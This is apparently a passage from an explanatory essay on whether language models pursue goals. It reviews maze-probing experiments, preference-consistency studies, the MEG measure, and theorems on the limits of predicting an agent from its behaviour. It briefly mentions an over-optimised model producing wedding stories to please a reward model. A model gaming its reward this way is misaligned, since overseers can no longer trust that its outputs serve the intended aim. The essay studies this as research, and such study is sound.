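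About 83% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one, so some of the mistakes may have come from an imprecise representation of the grid. But some wrong moves would match the reconstructed grid by chance, since there are only four possible moves.

Other probes were used to test for plans. They predicted the model's next move 42% of the time from activations before it began to reason and 66% of the time from activations just before it answered, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The pre-reasoning probe also predicted the first five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline for routes, because they often continue in a straight line. After the model reasoned, probes recovered the map less accurately but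 predicted the next move more accurately.

These probes show that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the player or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once always changed it, but that replaces most of what the model has computed at those positions. There was stronger evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, because changing one feature changed the line that followed.

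Even if a model's internal map determines its moves, that would not show whether the model is an agent or only a predictor. A model that only predicts a competent player's next move also has to represent where the player and the goal are.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of models writing code, warns against treating goal-like text as evidence of a goal and looks for one in a model's internal computations. It finds evidence that models maintain a goal by repeatedly working it out from the context, rather than by storing a single version. A goal would then be more fragile than the word usually suggests, since changing the text could change it. When the maze researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and entering dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, did the same, and its reasoning focused on its current position and neglected earlier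 moves.

### Consistent choices between outcomes

*Utility Engineering* approaches goals through preferences. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these and made each model choose A or B, asking every question in both orders. They then fitted a value to each outcome so that the values predicted the choices:

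P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 on average, y is worth 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

More capable models made choices that fitted such values better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the groups of three options that the researchers sampled.

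A model's preference cycles can nearly disappear just because it becomes more decisive. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z, and independently answers each pairwise question in line with this ranking with probability q. The two possible cycles have probabilities q²(1 − q) and q(1 − q)², which add up to q(1 − q). If q is 0.6, cycles appear 24% of the time, almost as often as the 25% from random answers. If q rises to 0.99, they appear 1% of the time, even though the ranking is the same. The researchers compared models of different capability, not the same model before and after tuning, so we don't know how much of their result comes from greater decisiveness.

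The researchers argue that the models' preferences are more than a collection of biases. For example, models valued a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election at roughly the average of the values they gave to the individual candidates, weighted by likelihood. A list of memorised favourites wouldn't produce this pattern, but a good predictor of one consistent person would. The rankings also became more alike as models got larger, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the data the models share.

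In the experiment that came closest to testing whether models pursue goals, they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest in A-or-B choices just over 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to written answers, but naming a painting doesn't require a model to take any steps toward saving it.

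A preference counts as pursuit only if it affects what the model does to bring the outcome about, especially when that takes effort. Zhou and Ackerman found similarly consistent rankings, but the models wrote no better when a favourite outcome depended on their essays. They caution that they didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost, and that preferences could still affect effort in other settings. On present evidence, a consistent favourite predicts what a model will say when asked to choose, and in some cases what advice it will give.

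### What a collapsed predictor would score

The table compares two models that pursue no goal. One always gives the same output, and the other follows a fixed routine that responds to its input, such as measuring every block five times and stacking the two tallest.

| Measure | Same output every time | Fixed routine that responds to the input |
|---|---|---|
| MEG for the text it writes | Highest possible | Highest possible, if each prompt always gets the same reply |
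| MEG for reaching cheese that changes sides | 0 | Highest possible, if the routine is "go where the cheese is" |
| Use of abilities in the two-block tower | About 0, because the same two blocks are no better than a random pair | Up to 1 |
| Number of times it measures a block | High, if the repeated output is a measurement | High |
| Consistency of choices between outcomes | Low, because always answering "A" looks like indifference when the order is swapped | High for any fixed ranking, even alphabetical order |

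A model that always answers 97 would therefore fail the better measures. The wedding model is harder to classify, because it adapts each story to its opening but could still be following a routine. Every experiment in the table changes the situation, but none changes whether the outcome is worth reaching, as outcome devaluation does. The closest was the maze with a key but no door, where the key had no use and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went for it anyway.

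### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin with two odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, the mouse's MEG score for cheese is zero, which is also the highest possible score there, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it walks, and whether we call the mouse a collector of black holes depends on how we describe the situation. They concede that technical problems like these would be easy to fix.

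Their more serious objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The over-optimised model's stories are equally consistent with a goal of weddings, festive gatherings or text that the reward model would score highly. A test like the one with the threatened bride could separate some of these, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

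Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, so the first has to work out what the second is thinking, which may include guesses about the first. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, which would poorly describe two copies of Claude replying to each other.

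They find a similar problem in methods that look inside a network. One method trains a classifier to distinguish networks trained with rare rewards, which it treats as goal-directed, from networks trained with frequent rewards. The classifier can't reliably identify goal-directedness unless that assumption is correct.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. So the two sides disagree less than it seems. The question of how goal-directed a model is probably has no single answer unless we name a goal and an environment. Narrower questions do, such as whether a chatbot stops offering discounts once they lose money, or whether a mouse changes direction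 when the cheese moves.

### What behaviour leaves open

Knowing a system's goal doesn't settle how it will behave in new situations, even under generous assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that always chooses what it expects to be best by a known standard. It correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment it learned from, and we have unlimited data from that environment. They ask which decisions we can rule out when the environment changes.

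One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The AI must then treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. Under one account of how the disease works, the first treatment would now succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under another, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second 40%. Both accounts fit all the observations perfectly. Even though we know the AI's goal exactly, we can't know which treatment it will choose, because we can't know which account it has learned.

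The data still narrow the possible range of the AI's expected advantage from the second treatment, from [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.8]. Bellot and colleagues prove when such limits are tight enough to rule out a decision, which is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. If the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

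Their results are weaker still when the AI has learned a goal that is only close to the one we can observe. Suppose it aims for its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical measurement in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement indicates a healthy patient. The range of possible advantages for the second treatment then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know of no connection between the AI's idea of health and the measurement, the advantage could again be anything from −1 to 1. OpenAI's sentiment model has the same problem, because nobody knows whether it learned to aim for happy stories, for a high score from the reward model or for neither.

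According to another theorem, data from additional environments tighten the limits, especially when someone has deliberately changed a relevant condition in them. More data from the same environments don't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Another million stories from the prompts that led to weddings would therefore not help answer these questions.
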